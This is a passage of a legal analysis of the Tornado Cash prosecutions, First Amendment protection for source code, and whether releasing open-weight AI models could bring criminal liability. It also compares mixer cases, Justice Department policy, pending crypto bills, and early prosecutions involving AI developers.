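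The verdict form from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York has no mark beside either undecided charge. A federal jury must be unanimous to convict or acquit, so one juror can prevent a verdict. The other eleven may have wanted to convict Storm or to acquit him. In *Yeager v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to draw any conclusion from a jury's failure to decide a charge, because nobody can know why the jurors disagreed.

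The jurors may have agreed that Storm knew about the stolen money but disagreed about whether he wanted to help the thieves. That would fit the results, because his conviction required knowledge. But they could also have disagreed about whether the founders conducted any transactions themselves or whether Storm knew he was violating sanctions. Different jurors may have had different doubts about each charge.

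After the verdict, US Attorney Jay Clayton accused Storm of helping thieves, including North Korean hackers, to "move and hide" over $1 billion (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Founder of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*). The jury had convicted Storm of conspiring to move money but had not agreed on the laundering charge, which concerned whether he had conspired to hide it.

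The constitutional ban on trying someone twice for the same offence does not prevent a second trial after a jury deadlocks. The Supreme Court held in *Richardson v. United States* (1984) that prosecutors may try again because the first trial never reached an end. The new jury will have to consider the charges afresh, and Failla can revisit her rulings on evidence, including those on the messages of remorse.

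### The acquittal motion and the retrial

Storm filed his motion on 30 September 2025, asking Failla to acquit him of all three charges. Prosecutors opposed it on 12 November, and the defence replied a month later. In January Failla moved the next hearing to 9 April 2026. A month before that hearing, prosecutors told her they would retry the undecided charges and asked her to reserve about three weeks in October for the trial. The defence said it was premature to choose a date before she had ruled on the motion.

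On 24 April Failla set the retrial for 26 October, provided the charges survived the motion. She had not decided the motion by late August, so she moved the retrial to 26 April 2027, with a final conference on 20 April. She had still not ruled by early December 2026. Storm also awaits sentencing on his conviction, and Failla may postpone that sentencing until after the retrial.

If Failla finds the evidence on the undecided charges insufficient, prosecutors probably cannot appeal or retry Storm on them. The Supreme Court reached that result in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977), where a judge had acquitted two companies after a jury deadlocked. But if Failla acquits Storm of the charge on which the jury convicted him, prosecutors can appeal, because an appeals court could restore the verdict without another trial.

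The judge could also decide that prosecutors brought the case in the wrong place. Storm's lawyer, Brian Klein, has won that argument in the same court before. In 2025 the court threw out the fraud and manipulation convictions of his client Avraham Eisenberg, a cryptocurrency trader, partly because no rational juror could have found that the offences took place in New York (DeFi Education Fund's *Rule 29 and Rule 33 Motions*). Prosecutors appealed that decision.

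Winning on venue would give Storm less protection. In *Smith v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to retry a man who had been tried in the wrong district, because where a trial is held has no bearing on whether the defendant is guilty. Prosecutors could therefore try to bring the charges against Storm again in Washington state, where he lives, and another judge would have to decide what they must prove he agreed to do.

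## Whether publishing code or model weights is protected speech

Storm's acquittal motion also makes a First Amendment argument, which he could raise wherever prosecutors tried him. According to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*, his lawyers say that upholding the charges "would criminalize the publication of decentralized software."

The founders of Tornado Cash published its source code, the human-readable text of the program. They also deployed the program on Ethereum, where it began taking deposits, and operated a service around it with a website, a list of relayers and a company. American courts have usually treated publishing source code as speech and running a business as conduct that the government may regulate. Deployment is harder to classify because putting a program on a blockchain both makes its code visible to everyone and sets it running.

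A developer can publish an open-weight model without deploying it, since the weights do nothing until somebody runs them, but a developer that also sells hosted access is operating a service.

### The code-as-speech cases

In the 1990s the US government treated posting encryption software online as an export that required a licence, and two professors sued. Judge Krause reviewed their cases in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), when the Third Circuit had to decide whether files for printing guns are speech.

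In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit ruled for a professor who wanted to publish his encryption program. The majority considered source code expressive because cryptographers used it to state hypotheses precisely and check one another's work. It gave no opinion on object code, the machine language that a computer needs to run the program. A dissenting judge called encryption source code "a building tool" whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages. L33tz's *"This Is Not How The First Amendment Works" Storm Defense Tells SDNY* cites *Bernstein* for the principle that free software is free speech. However, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so it is not binding precedent.

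The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. They held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that what the code does matters only when a court decides whether the government can justify a restriction. They sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were justified.

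*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) matters most to Storm because it comes from the Second Circuit, which reviews Judge Failla's rulings. Eric Corley had posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs, in both source and object code. The court said that whether code is speech in the constitutional sense depends on who is communicating with whom. Commands that a programmer gives to a computer are not speech. Code shared with another programmer is speech, even if it is object code, because a person can learn from it. Code supplied to an ordinary user may be speech, depending on whether it conveys information to the user.

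The judges took part of this reasoning from *CFTC v. Vartuli*, a case decided a year earlier about software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers had encouraged customers to follow its signals mechanically. The Second Circuit held that software used this way was not protected speech, because it was meant to work without engaging the customer's mind or will. That description fits a Tornado Cash pool well, but not the pool's source code when someone reads it on GitHub.

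### What code says and what it does

Once a court finds that a law restricts speech, it asks whether the law applies because of the speech's topic or message. If so, the law is content-based and faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Otherwise, the law is content-neutral and faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The D.C. Circuit explained these steps in *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), a case about a device containing code that gets around digital locks, in a passage quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

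A ban on essays supporting mixers would face strict scrutiny, but a rule requiring mixer businesses to screen for stolen funds would be content-neutral, if it restricted speech at all.

Corley lost at this stage. The copyright statute applied to his program because the program could make a computer unlock a DVD, regardless of the ideas the code expressed, so the Second Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law.

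Under Krause's ruling, the code's function matters earlier in the analysis. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol. The federal government settled with the company in 2018 and approved release of its files "in any form". Blockworks described this as a concession that such instructions are speech, but a settlement sets no precedent. That November, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute gun-printing files to residents who lack a manufacturer's licence.

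Krause held that a publisher must first show that the restricted use of its code communicates ideas. "Purely functional code" gets no First Amendment protection, so the government does not have to justify restricting it. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint listed many file formats without explaining what the files communicated, and it had turned down a chance to add the details.

She reasoned that conduct does not become speech merely because it can teach something. Robbing a bank may show someone how to rob one, but nobody has a constitutional right to do it. The example fits running code better than publishing it, because posting a pistol file supplies a means of making a gun without making one, and posting a mixer's source code does not itself move any money.

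The company has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, its lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue that the Sixth Circuit was right to ask first whether code is speech and then whether the government may restrict it. They say courts treat threats and incitement to violence as speech despite their practical effects, and then ask when the government may punish them. They also report that a federal court in Florida adopted Krause's test within two weeks. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November 2026, and the Supreme Court had made no decision by early December, according to its docket page, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026).

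Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) described the ruling as partly good news for technology companies because the Third Circuit accepted that code can be protected speech. But a publisher seeking that protection must now first produce evidence of expression, which is easier for a professor publishing code on a course website than for a company publishing it as a product.

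### Failla's ruling on Storm's speech

Failla rejected Storm's First Amendment argument on 26 September 2024, when she refused to dismiss the case. She gave her reasons in a conference call and said she did not intend to publish a full written ruling.

She accepted that writing code can be protected expression, but she read the indictment as alleging that Storm had used code to further a scheme to launder money and evade sanctions. Coin Center quotes her as calling this "far from the expressive sort of coding that would merit First Amendment protection". According to Blockhead's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm's Case Proceeds to Trial* (2024), she added, borrowing a line from *Corley*, that what code is able to do "is not speech within the meaning of the First Amendment".

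In *Corley*, the judges first accepted that code can be speech, then used that line to help explain why a law restricting the program was content-neutral. Failla seems to have used it to conclude that Storm's conduct was not protected at all. Her conclusion is sound if the charges concern only the service. But if publishing the source code was part of the charged conduct, *Corley* would require the government to justify punishing it, and she skipped that step. She left the scope of the charged conduct to be settled at trial, saying that if the jury accepted that Storm was being prosecuted merely for writing code, "then it will acquit".

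Coin Center goes further, arguing that *Corley* is no longer good law because of *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale of records showing which drugs doctors prescribe, and wrote that creating and disseminating information is speech. Coin Center reasons that if prescription records are speech, so is software that protects privacy. It also objects to judges deciding whether a program expresses enough to deserve protection, and points out that people have used Tornado Cash for political association.

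Krause's reading of *Sorrell* is more accurate. The Supreme Court saw "a strong argument" that prescription records were speech but did not decide the point. It struck down Vermont's law because the state had singled out drug marketing, a message it disliked. Unlike code, prescription records also do nothing when loaded onto a computer. Coin Center concedes that the Second Circuit never explicitly overruled *Corley*, so Failla could not disregard it.

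In the briefs on Storm's acquittal motion, according to L33tz, prosecutors argued that he could have built a service able to identify users and block transactions. In the defence's paraphrase, they also warned that if his conduct were protected, "the President could not regulate banks and payment processors". Storm's lawyers answered that software always performs a function, so its function cannot be a reason to ignore what it expresses. They added that the prosecution burdens more speech than necessary because it discourages "any innovation touching privacy".

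The broadest version of Storm's argument fails because banks' payment systems also run on code, and that does not make banking rules censorship. This comparison is much weaker against somebody who publishes code and runs nothing. The lawyers hardly discussed the First Amendment at the April 2026 hearing, so Failla gave little sign of how she will resolve the issue.

### Speech that is part of a crime

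A separate rule removes protection from speech that is integral to a crime, such as a robber's demand that a cashier hand over the money. The leading case is *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice* (1949), in which unionised ice sellers picketed a supplier to make it stop selling to their non-union competitors. Missouri law prohibited such an arrangement, and the Supreme Court allowed the state to stop the picketing even though it was peaceful.

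Under this rule a court applies neither strict nor intermediate scrutiny, because it treats the words as a means of committing the offence. The Justice Department made a similar argument in its answer to Storm. It denied prosecuting him for posting code and said it was prosecuting him "for his use of it in furtherance of a profitable and illicit business", quoted in Protos' *DoJ claims Tornado Cash indictment is not about 'free speech'*.

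The exception for speech integral to criminal conduct requires a crime that exists apart from the speech. Otherwise a legislature could criminalize publishing a book and then deny the book protection because publishing it was integral to that crime. If Storm agreed with others to launder money, the First Amendment does not protect the messages and software updates that carried out the agreement. But if prosecutors' only evidence of the agreement were that he had published something launderers found useful, they would be relying on the exception to prove the crime.

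*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) shows that First Amendment protection can depend on a publisher's intent. Paladin sold a manual for contract killers, and a man who followed its instructions murdered three people. When the victims' relatives sued, Paladin accepted for the purposes of its motion that it had intended to help criminals. The Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not block the lawsuit. But it said the Constitution might protect a publisher who merely knew or could foresee that readers might misuse information.

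### Numbers that nobody wrote

Lawyers have even less guidance on model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech at all. *Bernstein* offers little help because the judges relied on the fact that people write and read source code. An algorithm calculates the weights, and nobody can understand a model by reading billions of numbers.

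*Corley* is more useful to developers, because it protected object code that few people could read. Krause's test has no fixed answer for any type of file, so each side could find support in it:

| What a court would consider | In favour of protecting weights | Against protecting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | They are data and do not run by themselves | Nobody writes or reads the numbers directly |
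| Use in context | Researchers study, compare and modify them | Many people download them only to run the model |
| Who communicates with whom | One research team shares its results with others | The file gives a computer the numbers it needs |
| Purpose | Others can check the results and build on them | Users get a working product |
| What they communicate | What the model learned in training | Nothing that a person can grasp without further tools |

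The best case for protecting model weights as speech starts with research. Like weights, a published genome is data that nobody can interpret without software, and few people would deny that publishing it is scientific communication. Releasing weights with a paper lets other researchers test the paper's claims, much as Bernstein's colleagues could test his algorithm. The law professor Robert Post argued in *Encryption Source Code and the First Amendment* that protection should depend on the social setting in which people use code, not on whether it is printed or electronic. On that view, weights exchanged among researchers have a strong claim to protection.

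The same download page may serve a university laboratory, a company that wants a cheap customer service assistant and a criminal. Krause drew a comparison with aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as technical tools even though they convey information. A pilot relies on a chart to fly, just as the company relies on the weights to answer its customers. A court would have to decide whether the laboratory's use protects the release as a whole, and neither Post's approach nor Krause's gives an easy answer.

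Developers could also argue that a model expresses their choices about what it should say and refuse. Blackman and Flores quote Justice Amy Coney Barrett's remark in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that an algorithm may "simply implement human beings' inherently expressive choice". But in the same opinion, Barrett asked whether that would still be true if a company let an AI tool decide which posts were hateful. Training a model to refuse certain requests is a human choice in her sense, but it is less clear that the resulting weights express that choice, and a user may remove the refusals anyway.

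A release usually contains more than weights. *Untangling AI Openness*, a broader policy paper by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, divides an AI system into parts that include data, source code, weights and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The paper a developer releases with a model is plainly speech, and *Junger* and *Corley* support treating the source code as speech too. A system prompt is ordinary prose, so publishing it would be speech even if giving it to the model is not. A court could therefore uphold a restriction on the weights and leave the developer free to publish everything else.

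Courts should probably treat publishing weights as speech and then apply intermediate scrutiny to laws aimed at what a model can do. That would let the government present evidence of danger without making every researcher prove that a file is expressive. The objection is that the most useful regulations might fail. In a note for the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Silva argues that modern First Amendment doctrine could become an insurmountable barrier to many software regulations, and that the Supreme Court may have to reconsider it.

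### Dangerous answers and dangerous actions

Intermediate scrutiny may not apply to every law about dangerous models. A Tornado Cash pool pays out Ether without conveying information to anyone. A model could do harm in a similarly direct way by breaking into a network on a user's command, but it could also give a person instructions for growing a pathogen. The danger would then come from information that a person reads and uses, as with Paladin's manual.

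A law aimed at certain answers from a model might be content-based. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court considered a ban on giving terrorist groups training and expert advice. It applied a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny because whether the speakers broke the law depended on what they said. It still upheld the ban, partly because people remained free to speak independently of the groups. A developer who uploads weights for everybody is not working with a terrorist group, so the government would need a different justification for restricting the release.

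Courts are also especially suspicious of laws that require permission before publication, and usually prefer the government to punish unlawful speech afterwards. But punishing someone after they publish model weights cannot retrieve the copies, so a regulator has a good reason to act before release.

Vagle proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights are speech. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove there that the law allows the ban. A licensing office for AI models could follow similar rules, although testing a model for dangerous abilities may take longer than reviewing a film.

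Some rules could prevent publication without expressly requiring a licence. For example, Nobel and colleagues argue that developers of the most advanced open-weight models could not have met the monitoring and post-release duties in California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. A court might treat such duties as a ban on release.

### What a speech defence could achieve

L33tz imagines prosecutors accusing Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system, of conspiring with North Korea because its computers probably run Linux. Torvalds would hardly need the First Amendment, because conspiracy requires an agreement and he has made none with North Korea. In most prosecutions over published software, the definition of the offence will protect an innocent developer before a constitutional defence is needed.

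A speech defence matters when the upload itself is the alleged crime. The developer could then argue that the government must justify punishing publication, and could ask the judge to read a vague statute narrowly. The defence would be much weaker for a developer who had agreed to supply a gang of hackers or sold them hosted access, and it would not protect an offer to help customers commit crimes. Prosecutors may also use protected speech as evidence of intent, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993). A jury could therefore hear that a developer had boasted online that a model would write ransomware for anyone.

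In mixed cases, a guilty verdict may not show which acts the jury relied on. In *Street v. New York* (1969), a man had burned an American flag while speaking contemptuously about it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the trial court might have punished him for his words. A developer could make the same argument if the jury might have convicted him merely for publishing code. Judges can reduce that risk by telling jurors that publication alone is not enough. Storm would have some difficulty making this argument, because prosecutors have agreed that creating Tornado Cash was not a crime.

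The Dutch judges did not accept Pertsev's ideal of financial privacy as an excuse. On appeal, his lawyers could rely on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows restrictions on expression only if they are necessary in a democratic society. They would first have to persuade the appeal judges that his conviction punishes him for publishing Tornado Cash's code, and not only for concealing stolen Ether.

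## How far each ruling binds other courts and prosecutors

*Van Loon* is the only Tornado Cash ruling that any other court has to follow, and it settles one question of sanctions law in three states. The other rulings affect the publisher of an AI model only if later judges choose to follow them.

### Binding and persuasive decisions

A precedent is an earlier decision that judges use to decide a later case. It is binding authority if the later judge must follow it even when she thinks it is wrong, and persuasive authority if she may follow it because its reasoning convinces her. The US Supreme Court's rulings on federal law bind every other American court. A regional appeals court's published rulings bind the federal trial courts in its region and its own later panels.

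Appeals courts do not bind one another. The Congressional Research Service (2026) described a recent environmental case in which one appeals court disagreed with another, the Federal Circuit, about whether people must raise their objection with an agency before suing it.

Only a decision's holding, meaning its answer to a legal question that the judges had to resolve, is binding. *Van Loon* held that immutable contracts are not property under IEEPA. Willett's comments about changeable contracts were dicta, or passing remarks, which a later judge may disregard.

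Findings of fact bind other courts even less. A jury that finds a man knew about a theft sets no rule for anyone else's case.

### The Treasury outside Texas

Willett's holding binds federal judges in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The Fifth Circuit treats alternative reasons for a result as holdings, so a trial judge in Dallas could not uphold new sanctions by calling a pool a contract or a service. The Treasury had until late January 2025 to seek further review, according to Mondaq's *CryptoLink November 2024 Updates* (2024), but the ruling still stands.

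Outside the Fifth Circuit, the Treasury can still argue that an unchangeable program is property. No other appeals court has ruled on the question, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Mendoza* (1984) that losing a legal question against one person does not stop the federal government from contesting it against another. Judge Pitman's order bars the Treasury from enforcing the old Tornado Cash designation, but sanctions on a different mixer would be a new case. Users of that mixer who live in Texas would benefit from suing there, because the Fifth Circuit's ruling binds federal district courts in the state.

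Even in Texas, the holding would rarely matter to an AI developer. It interprets the word "property" in IEEPA, so it does not bind a judge hearing a charge of laundering or computer crime. It would not help a developer challenge sanctions on a downloaded model either, because someone can own the downloaded copy.

### Judge Failla's rulings and the jury's verdict

A federal trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, or even the same judge in a different case, as the Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011). Judge Failla's ruling that section 1960 contains no control requirement is therefore binding only in Storm's prosecution, and she can revise it before the final judgment. She gave it without a full written opinion, so other judges have less reasoning to borrow.

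If, on appeal, the Second Circuit agreed with her about custody in a published opinion, trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont would have to follow that opinion. But the appeals court could also reverse the conviction because of venue without deciding the custody question, or affirm it in a summary order, which has no precedential effect under the court's rules.

The verdict sets no precedent. If the authorities caught Roman Semenov, he could dispute every fact, and another jury could acquit him on the same evidence. The verdict may not stand even against Storm. The DeFi Education Fund reported that Failla said its stability was "very much in play".

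The jury's verdict still matters in practice because it showed that twelve jurors could accept the prosecution's theory of money transmission. A developer deciding whether to plead guilty has to consider that, even if his lawyers think the theory is wrong.

### A Dutch judgment under appeal

Dutch law has no strict doctrine of binding precedent, and a statute from 1829 forbids judges from laying down general rules when they decide cases. In practice, lower courts follow the Supreme Court because it can overturn a judgment that departs from its reading of the law. The Court of East Brabant is a court of first instance, and its judgment against Pertsev is under appeal. Other Dutch judges can cite the judgment, but they have good reason to wait, because the appeal court may replace the lower court's reasoning even if it convicts him again.

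The Dutch judgment against Pertsev does not bind courts in other countries. However, a 2018 EU directive requires most member states to punish people who knowingly conceal criminal property. If a Dutch court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether that offence covers people who publish a program, the answer would bind courts in all those states. No Dutch court appears to have asked. Even a narrow answer might not help Pertsev, because the directive lets the Netherlands punish more than it requires.

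### Bitcoin Fog and Samourai Wallet

American prosecutors have won convictions against the people behind two other mixers. Roman Sterlingov ran Bitcoin Fog, an early mixer that took customers' bitcoin and later sent them other coins. Because it was custodial, he held the money and could have refused customers. A jury convicted him in 2024 of conspiring to launder money and of money transmission offences, and he received 12.5 years in prison, according to The Rage.

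The government's figures for Bitcoin Fog are hard to reconcile. The Department of Justice put the total at almost $400 million and said that most of it came from darknet markets, hidden websites that sell drugs and stolen data. According to The Rage, the government put the total at about $336 million, with only $78 million related to darknet markets.

In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld Sterlingov's conviction. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reported that the judges found his conduct sufficiently connected to Washington to try him there and accepted the forensic evidence linking him to the mixer.

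Storm also disputes venue, and prosecutors now cite the Bitcoin Fog ruling on that issue. The ruling is only persuasive authority in New York, and the facts differ. Bitcoin Fog took money from its customers and paid it back, so its operator dealt with them wherever they were. The two sides are arguing, in part, about whether Storm's website did something similar for users in New York.

The ruling does not settle the custody question, because Sterlingov's defence was that he had only used Bitcoin Fog, not that the service never held money. It is also of little use to the Dutch prosecutors, because the American evidence linked him to the mixer, whereas Pertsev admits that he built Tornado Cash and disputes where the deposits came from.

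Samourai Wallet is a closer comparison. Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill supplied a phone wallet whose users kept their own private keys, so the founders could not spend the coins. But the two men also ran a central server that combined several users' payments into one transaction, and they could have switched it off. The Department of Justice's *Sealed Superseding Indictment* accused them of having "developed, marketed, and operated" the service and earned millions of dollars in fees. Prosecutors had used the same three verbs to describe the Tornado Cash founders' conduct.

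The evidence of intent against Rodriguez and Hill of Samourai was stronger than the joke T-shirt cited in the Tornado Cash case. Prosecutors said that Rodriguez had called mixing "money laundering for bitcoin" in a private chat, and that Hill had recommended Samourai on a darknet forum to someone asking how to clean dirty coins.

Samourai Wallet's founders, Rodriguez and Hill, pleaded guilty before Judge Denise Cote on 30 July 2025, while Storm was on trial, according to the Department of Justice's *Founders Of Samourai Wallet Cryptocurrency Mixing Service Plead Guilty* (2025). They admitted conspiring to run a money transmitting business that moved criminal money, which carries a much lower maximum sentence than the laundering charge they also faced. They also accepted a $237 million forfeiture judgment, with $6.4 million due before sentencing, according to The Defiant's *Samourai Wallet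 Founders Plead Guilty, Agree to $237 Million Forfeiture*. Rodriguez received the maximum sentence of five years, and Hill received four.

| | Bitcoin Fog | Samourai Wallet | Tornado Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | The operator held customers' coins | Users kept their private keys | The pools held the coins, and the founders could not touch them after May 2020 |
| Control | The operator ran the whole service | The founders ran the server that arranged the mixing | The founders ran the website but could not change or stop the pools |
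| Marketing | Advertised on a Bitcoin forum as a way to make payments untraceable | Hill allegedly recommended it for dirty coins | The founders promoted it as a privacy tool |
| Outcome | Conviction by a jury, upheld on appeal | Guilty pleas | One conviction by a jury, two charges undecided |

The Samourai case could have tested whether someone who never holds coins can transmit them, but the founders' guilty pleas ended it before an appeals court could rule. According to Cote, quoted in Bitcoin Magazine's *Samourai Wallet Developers Plead Guilty*, the founders' admissions included the "transmission of funds derived from criminal offenses", but an admission is not a ruling on disputed law.

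No trial tested the sums in the Samourai Wallet case either. The Defiant reported more than $100 million in laundered proceeds. The IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service plead guilty* (2025) reported more than $200 million in illegal transactions, and its *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025) later gave a figure of over $237 million.

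For AI, the nearest equivalent of the Samourai server is hosted access to a model, not the release of its weights.

### What the Justice Department promised

Courts can rule only on the cases that prosecutors bring, so Justice Department policy may matter more to a developer than a precedent from another state. In April 2025, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memorandum called "Ending Regulation by Prosecution". According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), he directed prosecutors away from the licensing and registration parts of section 1960 and towards people who knowingly move criminal money. About five weeks later, prosecutors dropped the registration allegation against Storm.

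Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the department's Criminal Division, went further in a speech on 21 August 2025, two weeks after Storm's conviction. He said "merely writing code without ill intent is not a crime", according to The Block's *Writing code without ill intent is not a crime*. He also said the department would not approve new charges under 1960(b)(1)(C), the provision used against Storm, if the software was truly decentralised, did no more than automate transfers between users, and left no third party with custody and control of users' assets.

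Another note by Alston & Bird (2025) linked this limit to developers' reliance on FinCEN's 2019 guidance. The guidance does not bind the Justice Department, but Galeotti wanted prosecutors to consider it.

The limit fits the Tornado Cash pools well, but it might not have protected Storm even if it had existed in 2023. Prosecutors charged him over a service that included a website and a relayer system, and Galeotti said the department would consider the services a person provides "end-to-end". A developer who runs anything in addition to his published code therefore cannot be sure that the limit protects him.

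The two statements guide prosecutors but do not bind judges, who will not normally dismiss a charge because it departs from internal policy. According to The Rage, Peter Van Valkenburgh objected that a policy of discretion still lets the department find other charges. He added that the First Amendment protects the publication of speech regardless of the publisher's intent.

A later attorney general could also withdraw the policy. Most federal crimes have a five-year limitation period, so an administration taking office in January 2029 could still prosecute something a developer did in 2025. Congress extended the period for sanctions offences to ten years in 2024. The Supreme Court has sometimes protected people after officials told them their conduct was lawful, but Galeotti attached so many conditions about intent that few developers could safely rely on his speech.

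In March 2026, seven months after the speech, prosecutors asked to retry Storm for conspiracy to launder money and violate sanctions. The request is consistent with Galeotti's policy, which limited only new charges under section 1960. He said his division would keep prosecuting laundering and sanctions evasion. WilmerHale's *DOJ Signals Approach to Digital Assets* (2025) had warned that people who knowingly facilitate crime remained targets.

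The retrial is harder to reconcile with the spirit of Galeotti's speech. Bitcoin Magazine's *Curb Your Enthusiasm* quotes him as saying that if somebody misuses a neutral tool, prosecutors should pursue that person and "not the well-intentioned developer". Prosecutors can reply that Storm was not well-intentioned, but they could say this about any developer they want to charge. The assurance therefore gives the least protection to the developers prosecutors most want to charge, whether they publish mixers or models.

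### Bills in Congress

A statute would protect developers more reliably, because no attorney general could withdraw it. The Digital Asset Market Clarity (CLARITY) Act, a broad cryptocurrency bill, came closest to becoming such a statute. The House passed it in 2025, and the Senate Banking Committee approved its own version by 15 votes to 9 in May 2026, according to The Rage. In July, Senate Republicans merged that version with the Agriculture Committee's bill (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026)).

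The merged text includes the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, which senators Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden had introduced separately in January. Broadly, the act would not treat a developer as a money transmitter if he cannot move users' assets on his own. The DeFi Education Fund's *Reacting to the Latest Senate Clarity Act Text* (2026) found that the July text left this protection unchanged.

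According to the DeFi Education Fund, senators dropped an earlier proposal to amend section 1960 itself from the January draft of the CLARITY Act. Coinlive reported that Representatives Scott Fitzgerald, Ben Cline and Zoe Lofgren introduced a House bill to amend the section. The bill would limit section 1960 to those who control customers' assets and transfer funds for them. Failla found no such requirement in the current statute.

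That bill might come too late for Storm. Under a general federal rule, a change to a criminal law does not erase liability for earlier conduct unless Congress says so. His lawyers could answer that Congress had only clarified what section 1960 always meant.

Police and prosecutors' associations, including the National Sheriffs' Association and the National Association of Assistant US Attorneys, oppose the developer protection in the CLARITY Act. They argue that it would open gaps in money-laundering enforcement (Sandmark's *CLARITY Act Reignites Debate over Crypto Developer Liability* (2026)).

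The CLARITY Act then stalled on the Senate floor in a 49 to 50 vote on taking up the bill (EconoTimes, *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules*, 2026). NPR reported the setback on 15 September (*A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate*, 2026). The bill had still not passed by mid-November (Daodu, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, 2026), and it appears to have remained stuck in early December.

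All these bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Joseph Chalom, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Sharplink, expects no progress on the CLARITY Act until 2028 (EconoTimes' *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028* (2026)). The separate Lummis-Wyden bill had only been referred to committee as of Congress Docket's *Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act of 2026* (2026).

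### Whether the bills could cover AI models

The U.S. Senate's *Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act of 2026* would protect developers of "distributed ledger services involved in digital assets", but only from money transmission laws. It would not protect the release of model weights as such. A company that publishes an AI agent for sending cryptocurrency might qualify for that function, but the bill would not protect the company if a customer used the same agent to break into a hospital's network.

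The U.S. Senate's *Clarity Act* puts its section on "AI innovation labs" in a title on regulatory experiments and international cooperation, separate from the title that protects software developers.

Congress could write a similar protection for AI, but the law would need a different test. Control makes sense as the test for a mixer because a developer either can or cannot move a user's coins. Every developer of an open-weight model loses control over the copies that others download, so a rule protecting "non-controlling" developers would cover every release, including one that its developer knew to be dangerous.

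## Criminal liability for releasing model weights, tested on five cases

By early December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have charged the developer of an open-weight model over its users' crimes. Prosecutors have charged users instead. A man in southern Taiwan used Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, to make sexual images of children, which he sold online in October 2023. Taiwan's Ciaotou District Court (臺灣橋頭地方法院) gave him a suspended seven-month sentence. IBTimes UK's *Three Men Indicted Over Alleged $129 Million AI Fraud* (2026) described a New York indictment of three men who allegedly impersonated executives and lawyers with AI.

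### The closest prosecutions

The most similar conviction of developers comes from Shanghai. Two people whom the press calls Wang and Li created AlienChat, a companionship chatbot, in 2023. It used an overseas AI model, according to China Daily. In September 2025 a court convicted both of producing obscene material for profit, and sentenced Wang to four years in prison and Li to 18 months. The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reported that the court had relied on a random sample of 12,495 chats from 150 paying users, of which 3,618 were obscene.

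That is about 29%, close to the share of stolen Ether that the Dutch judges found in Tornado Cash. But the sample covered only paying users, and most of AlienChat's 116,000 registered users did not pay.

The reasoning also resembles the Dutch judgment against Pertsev. The Chinese court treated the people behind the app as the producers of the text, even though users typed the requests and a model wrote the replies. Unlike the Tornado Cash founders, Wang and Li could read the chats, change the app's instructions and switch it off. Nobody seems to have charged the maker of the underlying model. The appeal court adjourned the case in January 2026 to hear technical experts (Zhang, 2026, *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*), and no ruling appears to have followed.

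Florida has gone furthest in the United States. On 21 April 2026, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a deadly shooting at Florida State University, after prosecutors read the alleged gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026).

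ChatGPT is not a person, so Uthmeier would have to show what people at OpenAI did and intended. His office subpoenaed the company's policies and training materials on users who threaten others. The Florida Attorney General's Office noted that Florida treats anyone who aids a crime as equally responsible for it. An aider still has to intend to help, however. Ramsden and Loring (2026), two lawyers writing for the firm Jones Walker, called the investigation one of the first public attempts by a US state to explore whether an AI developer can be criminally liable for a user's violence.

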